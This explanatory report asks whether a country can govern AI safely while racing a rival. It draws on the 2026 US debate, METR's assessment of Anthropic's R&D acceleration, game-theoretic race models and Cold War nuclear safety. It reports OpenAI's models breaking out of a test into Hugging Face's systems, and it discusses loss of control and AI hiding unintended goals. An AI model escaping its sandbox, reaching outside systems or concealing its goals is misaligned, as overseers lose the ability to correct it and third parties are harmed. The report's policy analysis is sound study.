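# Can a country govern AI safely at home while racing a rival state?

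## What it would mean to govern AI safely at home during a race

Since the mid-2010s, analysts have described the United States and China as rivals in a race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power, and in the United States private companies build the leading systems. Some of those companies' leaders now warn that the systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses them to do great harm or because people lose control of them. A country usually protects itself from a dangerous industry through its own laws, regulators, auditors and courts. People disagree about whether these protections can work on AI while the country is racing a rival, and in September 2026 that disagreement came to dominate the American debate.

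On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down in making its models more capable. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The warnings followed an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The day after the essay appeared, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". President Donald Trump similarly told reporters that the United States leads China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

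Johnson's claim has a narrow and a broad version. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, quotes him opposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" and supporting action that is "done right", which leaves room for a careful statute. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reports the broad version from the same interview, that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development. That would count against a careful law too, since almost any rule worth having slows developers somewhat. Trump went further and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, though he also denied "downplaying" the risks.

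David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, gave the executives a different answer. He wrote that if they wanted to be careful, they should go ahead without "anyone else's permission". But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which is why a common rule binding every developer in a country is appealing. Such a rule can solve the problem among American companies, but it does not restrain foreign ones, and Johnson's objection is strong on that point.

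### The race and its two dangers

In a race, two states, or developers within them, each try to reach some level of AI capability first because they expect the first to gain a lasting advantage. Two countries that both build AI without this expectation are not racing, and whether China is racing in this sense is open to dispute. The lead is how many months one side's most capable systems are ahead of the other's. Frontier developers are the companies or agencies that train the most capable models of the day.

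Misuse is the use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a seizure of power. People already misuse AI on a smaller scale. According to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*, Anthropic described in September how several actors had used its Claude models for purposes including weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. The catastrophic version would be similar help for someone who wants to make a pathogen that spreads between people.

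Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. The Hugging Face breach met the first part of that definition, because OpenAI's models did something that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. Such an episode would become a catastrophe if the operators could not shut the system down or could not undo its damage.

These dangers call for somewhat different protections. A company can limit misuse by controlling who has access to a model and what the model will help with. Loss of control can begin on the developer's own computers before the model is released, so a rule that applies only to releases would not cover it.

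Domestic governance covers the rules and bodies inside one country that can watch, correct or stop those who build and use AI. It includes regulators, courts and company boards with the power to dismiss an executive, but not a treaty with China.

### Why a race makes this hard

Testing a model, investigating odd results and fixing problems takes time. The safety–speed trade-off is the delay or lost capability that a developer accepts to do this work. Its size depends on how the rule is designed. Suppose a country leads by four months and a regulator holds each new model for three months of testing. If all work stops during the hold while the rival keeps going, one hold cuts the lead to one month and a second puts the country behind. If the developer may train its next model while the regulator tests the current one, the hold may do little more than delay sales, but work on the next, more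 powerful model continues unchecked.

The rival may use the time, and domestic law cannot stop it. Defenders of speed can fairly argue that a Chinese system without safeguards could hurt Americans regardless of American law. But an out-of-control American system would hurt them too, and perhaps sooner if American developers are ahead. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues for a slowdown while models are around the human level, so that companies can test what they have built. Without one, he thinks the more likely outcome is a superintelligent system, far beyond human ability, that has goals its makers did not intend and can hide them. People who share this judgement will place little value on winning the race, while those who find it far-fetched will resent the delay.

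The government that would have to impose the delay also wants to win the race. Regulators in most industries have to withstand pressure from the companies they oversee. During a race, they also face pressure from officials in their own government who believe, as Trump says he does, that the winner takes everything.

### How large the lead is

Public estimates of the United States' lead over China are rough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces, while developers keep a closed model's weights private. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models and the leading American companies keep theirs closed, so the four-month gap is an indirect measure of the lead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body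 that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, but only on cyber tasks.

Neither figure measures one country's overall lead over the other. Both countries produce open and closed models, since some American companies publish weights and some Chinese ones do not. Hacking is one ability among many, and two models are a small sample of a country's output. A bigger problem is that outside testers can usually measure only what a developer lets them access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in early November. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes them as better than any model the public has seen. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

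Wiblin thinks it entirely possible, though he offers no proof, that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, the two states have much the same models, and slower American development would slow China as well.

### How much time oversight may have

A lead measured in months also depends on how fast each side is moving. If the leader has doubled its pace and the rival has not, the progress the leader made in four months will take the rival eight.

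The closest outside look at the leader's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development (R&D). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing over eleven weeks, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

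The team estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on benchmark results. Since October 2025, its models' scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

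The team was confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Much more tentatively, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions are still minor. In informal polls, employees estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The team gave these polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

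Lorica notes that the estimate of a doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. A government has to worry about all frontier developers, so 1.4 may be the more useful number for it. The index also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. The team saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work, and Infobae reports that it has no confidence in that conclusion.

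Some readers took the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, could be near. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" puts it possibly less than a year away.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, expects much slower progress. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real research is messy, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far weaker performance than popular forecasts imply. By his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted.

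OpenAI's own figures partly support both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. So people remain central to the work, as Naam would expect, but the success rate doubled in seven months. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data. He and METR are mostly looking at different companies, and both could be right about the ones they studied.

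If Naam is right, a legislature probably has time to draft a law, debate it and build an agency. If the fast view is right, a law that takes two years to pass and come into force could arrive after the period it was meant for. An overseer that wrongly prepares for the fast case wastes effort and perhaps some of the lead, but the harm from wrongly preparing for the slow case may be impossible to repair.

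### Five tests of robust governance

A country can have a statute, an agency and a signed pledge and still be unable to stop anything. Whether governance at home would keep working during a race depends on five conditions.

**The overseer can see what is happening.** The METR assessment shows how far access can go. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence its team had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, and it means a race gives developers a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. An inspector with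 a duty of confidence could avoid much of this problem, but the public would still not see the redacted evidence.

Company disclosures are a poor substitute. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also said the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose regular metrics instead, including the capital share of AI R&D spending, partly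 to find out whether oversight is keeping up.

**The country can order a stop.** This requires a working off switch and legal authority over the activity to be stopped. A power to block releases, for example, would not have applied to Anthropic's three unreleased models, which the company was already using in its research.

**It is independent of those who want speed.** Independence comes in degrees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access and computing credits, and Anthropic could have declined to invite it. A government agency can demand access by law, but its director may answer to a president who has promised to win the race.

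**It can act in time.** Rodriguez points out that if each model helps to build the next, each round leaves less time to check the new model before it starts on that work. Legislatures follow their own schedules. When Congress returned from recess on 14 September, during the alarm, the House had four legislative days left before members left to campaign. METR's correction to the August risk report came roughly two to three months after the report, which is a large part of a four-month lead.

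**It holds when the rival seems to be gaining.** Nobody can measure the lead reliably, so officials will act on what they believe it to be. An impressive Chinese release, or a rumour of one, could be enough to change that belief. Johnson's argument can also be made whatever the size of the lead, because a comfortable lead is worth protecting and a thin one is too risky to lose. If officials accept the argument when the lead is four months, it is hard to see why they would resist it when the lead is one month.

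## Why racing cuts into safety: models and a laboratory experiment

A government or company that thinks its lead is shrinking has a reason to trade safety for speed. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how strong that reason is and what would weaken it. Their models are crude and many of the inputs are guesses, but anyone who builds one has to state exactly why the careful developer loses.

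### What a lead buys

The best-known model of how racing cuts into safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Bova, Müller and Harack, restates it. In the model, several teams race to build an AI system powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how quickly it could build the system without precautions, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster that would wipe out everything the teams hoped to gain.

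A win is worth 1 if there is no disaster, so the winner's expected payoff equals its safety level, *s*. A loser's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 is just as happy for a rival to win, while a team with *e* = 1 regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Now suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, since its payoff rises with *s*, but it must not become so slow that the follower passes it. To pass, the follower has to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, and it can then expect a payoff of slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will stay behind as long as

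*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

In one example, the leader has a capability of 1.0, the follower has 0.8, and enmity is 0.8. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. The follower could win only with a safety level below 0.05, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than losing. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower would choose a level just under 0.3 and win, and the leader's expected payoff would drop from 0.25 to about 0.06.

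Doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level. The leader in this example knows that disaster is likely but accepts the risk because it considers losing nearly as bad. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests an enmity close to 1.

Bova and colleagues propose reducing the enmity through a windfall clause, in which companies agree in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, so that losing hurts less. If the companies in the example pledged half the prize to causes they valued 60% as much as winning it themselves, the effective enmity would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the leader's safety level would rise to 0.4. Courts could in principle enforce such a contract between two American companies, but not between the US and Chinese governments. Even between American companies, the winner might become powerful enough to ignore the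 courts.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can be safer when they know less about each other. Suppose two teams' capabilities are each drawn at random between 0 and 1, with enmity at 1. If both teams can see both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. That lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

If neither team knows even its own capability, each expects to win half the time. Adding a little safety makes a win more valuable by that amount and lowers the chance of winning by the same amount. The gain counts only half the time, and the loss is multiplied by *s*, the value of a win. They balance when *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Knowledge raises the risk here because teams that discover they are nearly level give up almost all their safety. Extra competitors also raise it because the leader is then usually less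 far ahead. With five teams and full knowledge, the chance of disaster would be 83%.

### Do people race this way?

In the worked example the follower ends up less careful than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how real people behave in a similar race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

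In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A safe round earned 1 unit of the game's currency if the rival also played safe and 0.6 if the rival did not. An unsafe round earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which tied players shared.

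The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. These rules make it very tempting to play unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win by half a step, and even in the 90% group it brings only a 10% risk of a setback.

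The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned, which makes it weaker evidence.

Most clearly, players tended to copy each other. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, but this result is fragile. When both players had just played safe, its statistical significance depends on whether the regression includes the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) or leaves it out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just taken a risk against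 a safe rival, those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose the unsafe option than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show that one round's choice caused the next.

Probably only the general tendency carries over to states. The players were strangers on the internet who acted as companies, without advisers, voters or laws. They knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were, while governments have to guess. Most importantly, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin both countries. If officials behave like the players, the copying is the more worrying pattern. A report that China has dropped a safeguard could lead the United States to drop one too, whatever the size of the lead.

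### Three companies under one rule

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to estimate how many months safety would need, which neither the 2016 model nor the experiment does. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies in one country during what the paper calls the takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

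Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Running a powerful model brings some danger every month, and training a stronger one with unknown properties adds more. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers from then on. A company that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each level.

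In the model, racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for the three companies together, the research share drops to 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.8%, or to 4.1% if the rule also raises the safety share to 25%. At a 0.06% share, research nearly stops, and the companies get through the takeoff period only because their computing power keeps growing.

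Two separate problems make the companies race. The first is that they are competing to lead the market. In Gan's model, a company that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning that lead, but if all three companies slow down equally, nobody's odds change. The second is that a catastrophe that starts at one company ruins all three, yet each company ignores the others' losses when it decides how fast to go.

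Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce the danger of catastrophe for a company to accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for the wait. A racing company requires 8.3%, of which 0.25% is for the wait, 0.5% for the shared hazard and about 7.5% for the contest.

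Without the contest, the companies would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the harm it could do, the chance would be 33%. Each problem makes the other worse, so the contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which problem is removed first. That share is 91% if the contest is removed first, 39% if it is removed second, and 65% on average.

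A company that slows down alone achieves much less. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share by itself, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. This makes Sacks's advice to worried executives look weak.

Safety rules that don't limit speed also reduce the risk only modestly. If a regulator makes every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the companies race harder in response and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan sees the same weakness in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and the race would end even without a limit on speed, but foreign rivals could read the findings too.

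### Where the numbers come from

These figures describe a scenario, as Gan acknowledges. Four of the inputs come from a worked example published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the three companies, the 18 months, the 75%, and a roughly 40% chance of catastrophe under a safety-case regime. A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the group's example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judges that this would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, but no country has tried such a regime.

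Gan uses the 40% to work out how productive safety research is, assuming that the regime would do as much good as a twelve-month halt at the start of the takeoff period. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, and chose the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would race at exactly that share. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could help if companies race this hard and the danger is 75%, but it is not evidence that either is true.

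The result also depends heavily on safety research making progress while capabilities are delayed. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and in the model even a common rule would not slow the companies at all. The 69 months are therefore doubtful if safety research can't advance much without more powerful models to study. The direction of the result depends less on the starting level of danger. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8%, although the contest then explains only 44% of the gap on average.

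### A rule that stops at the border

A rule that binds all American companies ends the race between them, but not the race between countries. A Chinese developer still has as much to gain from finishing first, and its American rivals are now slower.

Suppose a rival is four months behind the United States, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models, and goes through the takeoff period at full speed, finishing in month 22. The table gives a rough budget for this case. Its delays and risks follow Gan's model, and the last column compares the American finish with the rival's.

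| American policy | American finish | Extra delay | Chance of catastrophe from American companies | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, with 50% of computing power in research | Month 18 | None | 75% | United States, by 4 months |
| Halve the research share to 25% | Month 22 | 4 months | 66% | About level |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | Month 30 | 12 months | 47% | Rival, by 8 months |
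| Common rule without a limit on delay | Month 69 | 51 months | 5.8% | Rival, by 47 months |

A four-month lead covers about 8% of the 51 extra months. Using all of it only reduces the danger from American companies from 75% to 66%. With a lead of seven months, the top of the UK AI Security Institute's range for cyber tasks, the United States would still be 44 months short. The table also leaves out any catastrophe the rival might cause.

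The 2016 model helps explain why a government might reject a strict law even if the law made the world safer. In the worked example, if the leader's country passes a law requiring full safety, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to about 20%. But the leader's government, with its enmity of 0.8, values this outcome at only 0.16. It valued the reckless race at 0.25 because it would win that race. If these values are all it cares about, it will repeal the law. The example also favors the law by assuming that the rival takes every precaution it can take and still win.

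### Models with a foreign rival

A follower learns from the leader, and when the leader stops there is less left to learn. The budget leaves this effect out because it holds the rival's speed fixed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds it to the same takeoff model. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas and methods.

A follower whose own research runs at a steady pace catches a halted leader after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. When *u* is about 4, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind needs twelve months.

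A lead therefore allows more delay than the simple budget suggests, though far less than 51 months. Under the 0.06% rule, the follower overtakes after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the end, the leader's companies have to put at least 0.85% of their computing power into research, and they then finish in about month 47. The worldwide chance of catastrophe is 72%, compared with 80% when both countries race, and most of it now comes from the follower. The best constant research share is 2.5%, which lowers the chance to 57%. A rule that sets research at 5% and safety at 25% lowers it further, to 41%. In this model, a domestic law alone could therefore reduce the danger considerably, but what remains is more than regulators would accept in another industry.

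Some rules make things worse, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, which resembles the cap in the safety-case regime. If the foreign rival is ignored, the ceiling reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With the rival racing, it raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous models and less safety knowledge. Delay early in the period does not have this drawback. A legislature could easily make this mistake, because it seems sensible to tighten restrictions as the danger grows.

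Acting alone, the leader does best by pausing for twelve months at the start and moving its research computing power into safety. The worldwide chance of catastrophe is then 29%, and it falls only to 27% if both countries pause for those twelve months. An agreement becomes valuable when it makes a longer pause possible, since the chance falls to 7% if both countries pause for two years. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months.

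All these figures assume that the first country to finish can somehow protect the world from the second. If it cannot, and the follower also finishes, the leader's twelve-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe and the two-year mutual pause leaves 79%. The twelve-month catch-up time is also a guess from the AI Futures Project. It implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, a share nobody has measured. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need the leader's work would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

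Domestic law can lengthen the lead by protecting research from theft and copying. Halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months to the time the rival needs to catch up. If the leader uses those months to pause for longer, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls by 11 percentage points in total.

In Gan's simulations of domestic rules, the rival races no matter what the leader does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which both sides can adjust their speed at any time. The players are two companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research advances. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, and only then, a disaster can strike and end both companies' profits.

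Whether the companies race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, the companies will not both keep racing unconditionally, because the leader gains by pausing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

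With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Between these limits, either racing or a safe pace can last, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. In this middle range, Johnson's argument that regulation would lose the race is correct if China will race regardless, but if China would have slowed down in response, acting on his argument produces the race he fears. A domestic law that visibly slowed every American developer might change China's expectations, but it would be a gamble.

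The gamble is worse when developers can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can keep a new model secret, the further it can get ahead before its rival reacts. In much of the middle range, developers keep to a safe pace only if secrecy is brief, but if racing is dangerous enough, they do so however long secrecy lasts. Anthropic's three unreleased models suggest that such secrecy is already normal within the United States.

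This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that knowing a rival's position can raise the risk. But the teams in the 2016 model choose once and cannot react, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond when one speeds up. Governments can react too, so openness between them looks more useful than the 2016 model suggests. They would still need a way to see what a rival's laboratories have built but not released.

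## American nuclear weapons safety in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, each afraid of falling behind the other. Over the same decades, American engineers made their country's weapons far less likely to explode by accident, which shows that a state can make a dangerous technology safer while it races. But the improvements came slowly, and engineers sometimes knew of a danger and had a remedy more than a decade before the government fixed the weapons.

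A nuclear weapon must always explode when the president orders it to and never explode otherwise. These demands conflict because each switch added to prevent an accident is another part that can fail in a war. American policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which left the armed services plenty of room to argue that a safeguard interfered too much with operations.

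Several bodies shared responsibility for nuclear weapons safety. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, designed and built the weapons through its laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear parts, and Sandia designed most of the rest, including the safety switches. The armed services set the requirements and eventually held most of the finished weapons. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the commission.

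### Three bomber accidents

Until 1968 the Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy its whole bomber force on the ground. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on one of these flights broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review that reconstructs what happened to one of the bombs. A crew member was supposed to pull out a pin from the cockpit before the bomb could power itself, but the twisting of the aircraft pulled it out instead. As the bomb fell, its generator started, its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened, a timer ran and its batteries came on. When it hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode because the crew had never operated the last switch, ready/safe,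 which needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, later wrote that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe when an H-bomb nearly detonated on the East Coast in 1961. Switches of this type had operated by mistake in about thirty other incidents. The public could not read Jones's assessment until 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

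Official accounts still differ on whether the other bomb's conventional explosive detonated on impact. The 1987 review records that it did, while a joint history by the Defense and Energy departments records no explosion. History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* reports that the crash had put this bomb in the "armed" setting by the time it hit the ground.

When the plane crashed, Sandia had already designed a modification, not yet installed, that would have made the bomb respond better to such an accident (Stevens, 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*). The modification came out of a 1957 review of the stockpile. After the crash, the Air Force took its other bombs of this type off alert until it had installed the change. As far as Stevens knew, nobody was responsible for checking whether such repairs reached the weapons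 on time.

On 17 January 1966, another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, in southern Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. On 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The explosive in all four of its bombs detonated, again scattering plutonium. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, because the explosive did not compress the bombs' nuclear cores in the way a chain reaction requires.

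The Air Force ended the flights in 1968, seven years after Goldsboro. By then the United States also had missiles in silos and on submarines that could survive a surprise attack, so ending the flights reduced its readiness less than it would have in 1961. After the flights ended, no accident with an American weapon scattered plutonium up to 1990, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell.

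### One-point safety

A bomb's nuclear core sits inside a shell of conventional explosive. Detonators set off the bomb by firing the shell at several points at once, which squeezes the core evenly. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the shell at a single point. Engineers call a bomb one-point safe if such a detonation releases almost no nuclear energy.

Crews kept the nuclear core of early bombs separate and inserted it shortly before use. From about 1957, the services received sealed weapons with the core permanently inside. These were quicker to use, but any crash now involved a complete bomb. The three weapons laboratories responded with joint safety recommendations. Even so, each weapon had its own limit on the chance of a nuclear yield if its explosive detonated at a single point. In 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission,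 replaced these limits with a single standard. If the explosive detonated at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT could not exceed one in a million.

Walske also required the protection to come from the design of the core and explosive, without a separate safety device. Officers worried that a safeguard could disable a weapon, and the Navy had recently seen this happen with the W47, a warhead for its submarines. The W47 relied on a mechanical device to prevent an accidental explosion, and the device was so unreliable that the Navy could not count on the warhead to work in a war. After years of failed repairs, the government had to replace the warheads.

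One-point safety did not stop the explosive from scattering plutonium, as the accidents at Palomares and Thule had shown. The laboratories therefore developed an insensitive explosive that is much harder to set off in a crash. It has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the ordinary explosive, which makes a warhead heavier, and the services wanted the largest possible yield for the weight. In 1983 the designers of the W88, a new submarine warhead, chose the ordinary explosive. In 1990 Drell's panel considered whether the country should stop and redesign the missile that carried the W88.

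### Coded locks and the Joint Committee

Officials also feared that someone would use a weapon without the president's order. By 1960 American bombs were on alert aboard NATO allies' aircraft, with American custodians nearby. The Joint Committee questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs, according to a historical account reposted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

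Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 with members from both chambers and gave it unusual power. It could write legislation as well as hold hearings, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. Its members therefore knew secrets that most of Congress did not, but the committee struggled to keep them. Ramey recalls in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that after one closed meeting in 1960, a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning. President Eisenhower then discussed the custody of weapons in public.

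In December 1960 members of the committee toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos. Agnew knew that Don Wilkes at Sandia had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Wilkes had meant it for demolition charges. Soldiers place these by hand, so an ordinary safety sensor would have no fall or acceleration to detect. Agnew realized that the switch could also serve as a lock if the code was kept away from the weapon. Engineers called it a prescribed action link, but the services insisted on "permissive action link," a change that Stevens connects to the dispute over civilian and military control.

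Three committees of officers and defense officials studied locks for nuclear weapons in 1961 and 1962, and some concluded that guards were enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Other critics warned that rushed hardware would make the weapons less reliable.

President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, answered the critics in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He wrote that the locks were simple and would not make the weapons less reliable. He expected them to protect against a deranged individual and to deter troops from using a weapon without orders during a crisis. They could not guarantee that an enemy would be unable to use a weapon it seized. Wiesner listed five options. The cheapest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and some allied aircraft.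 On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

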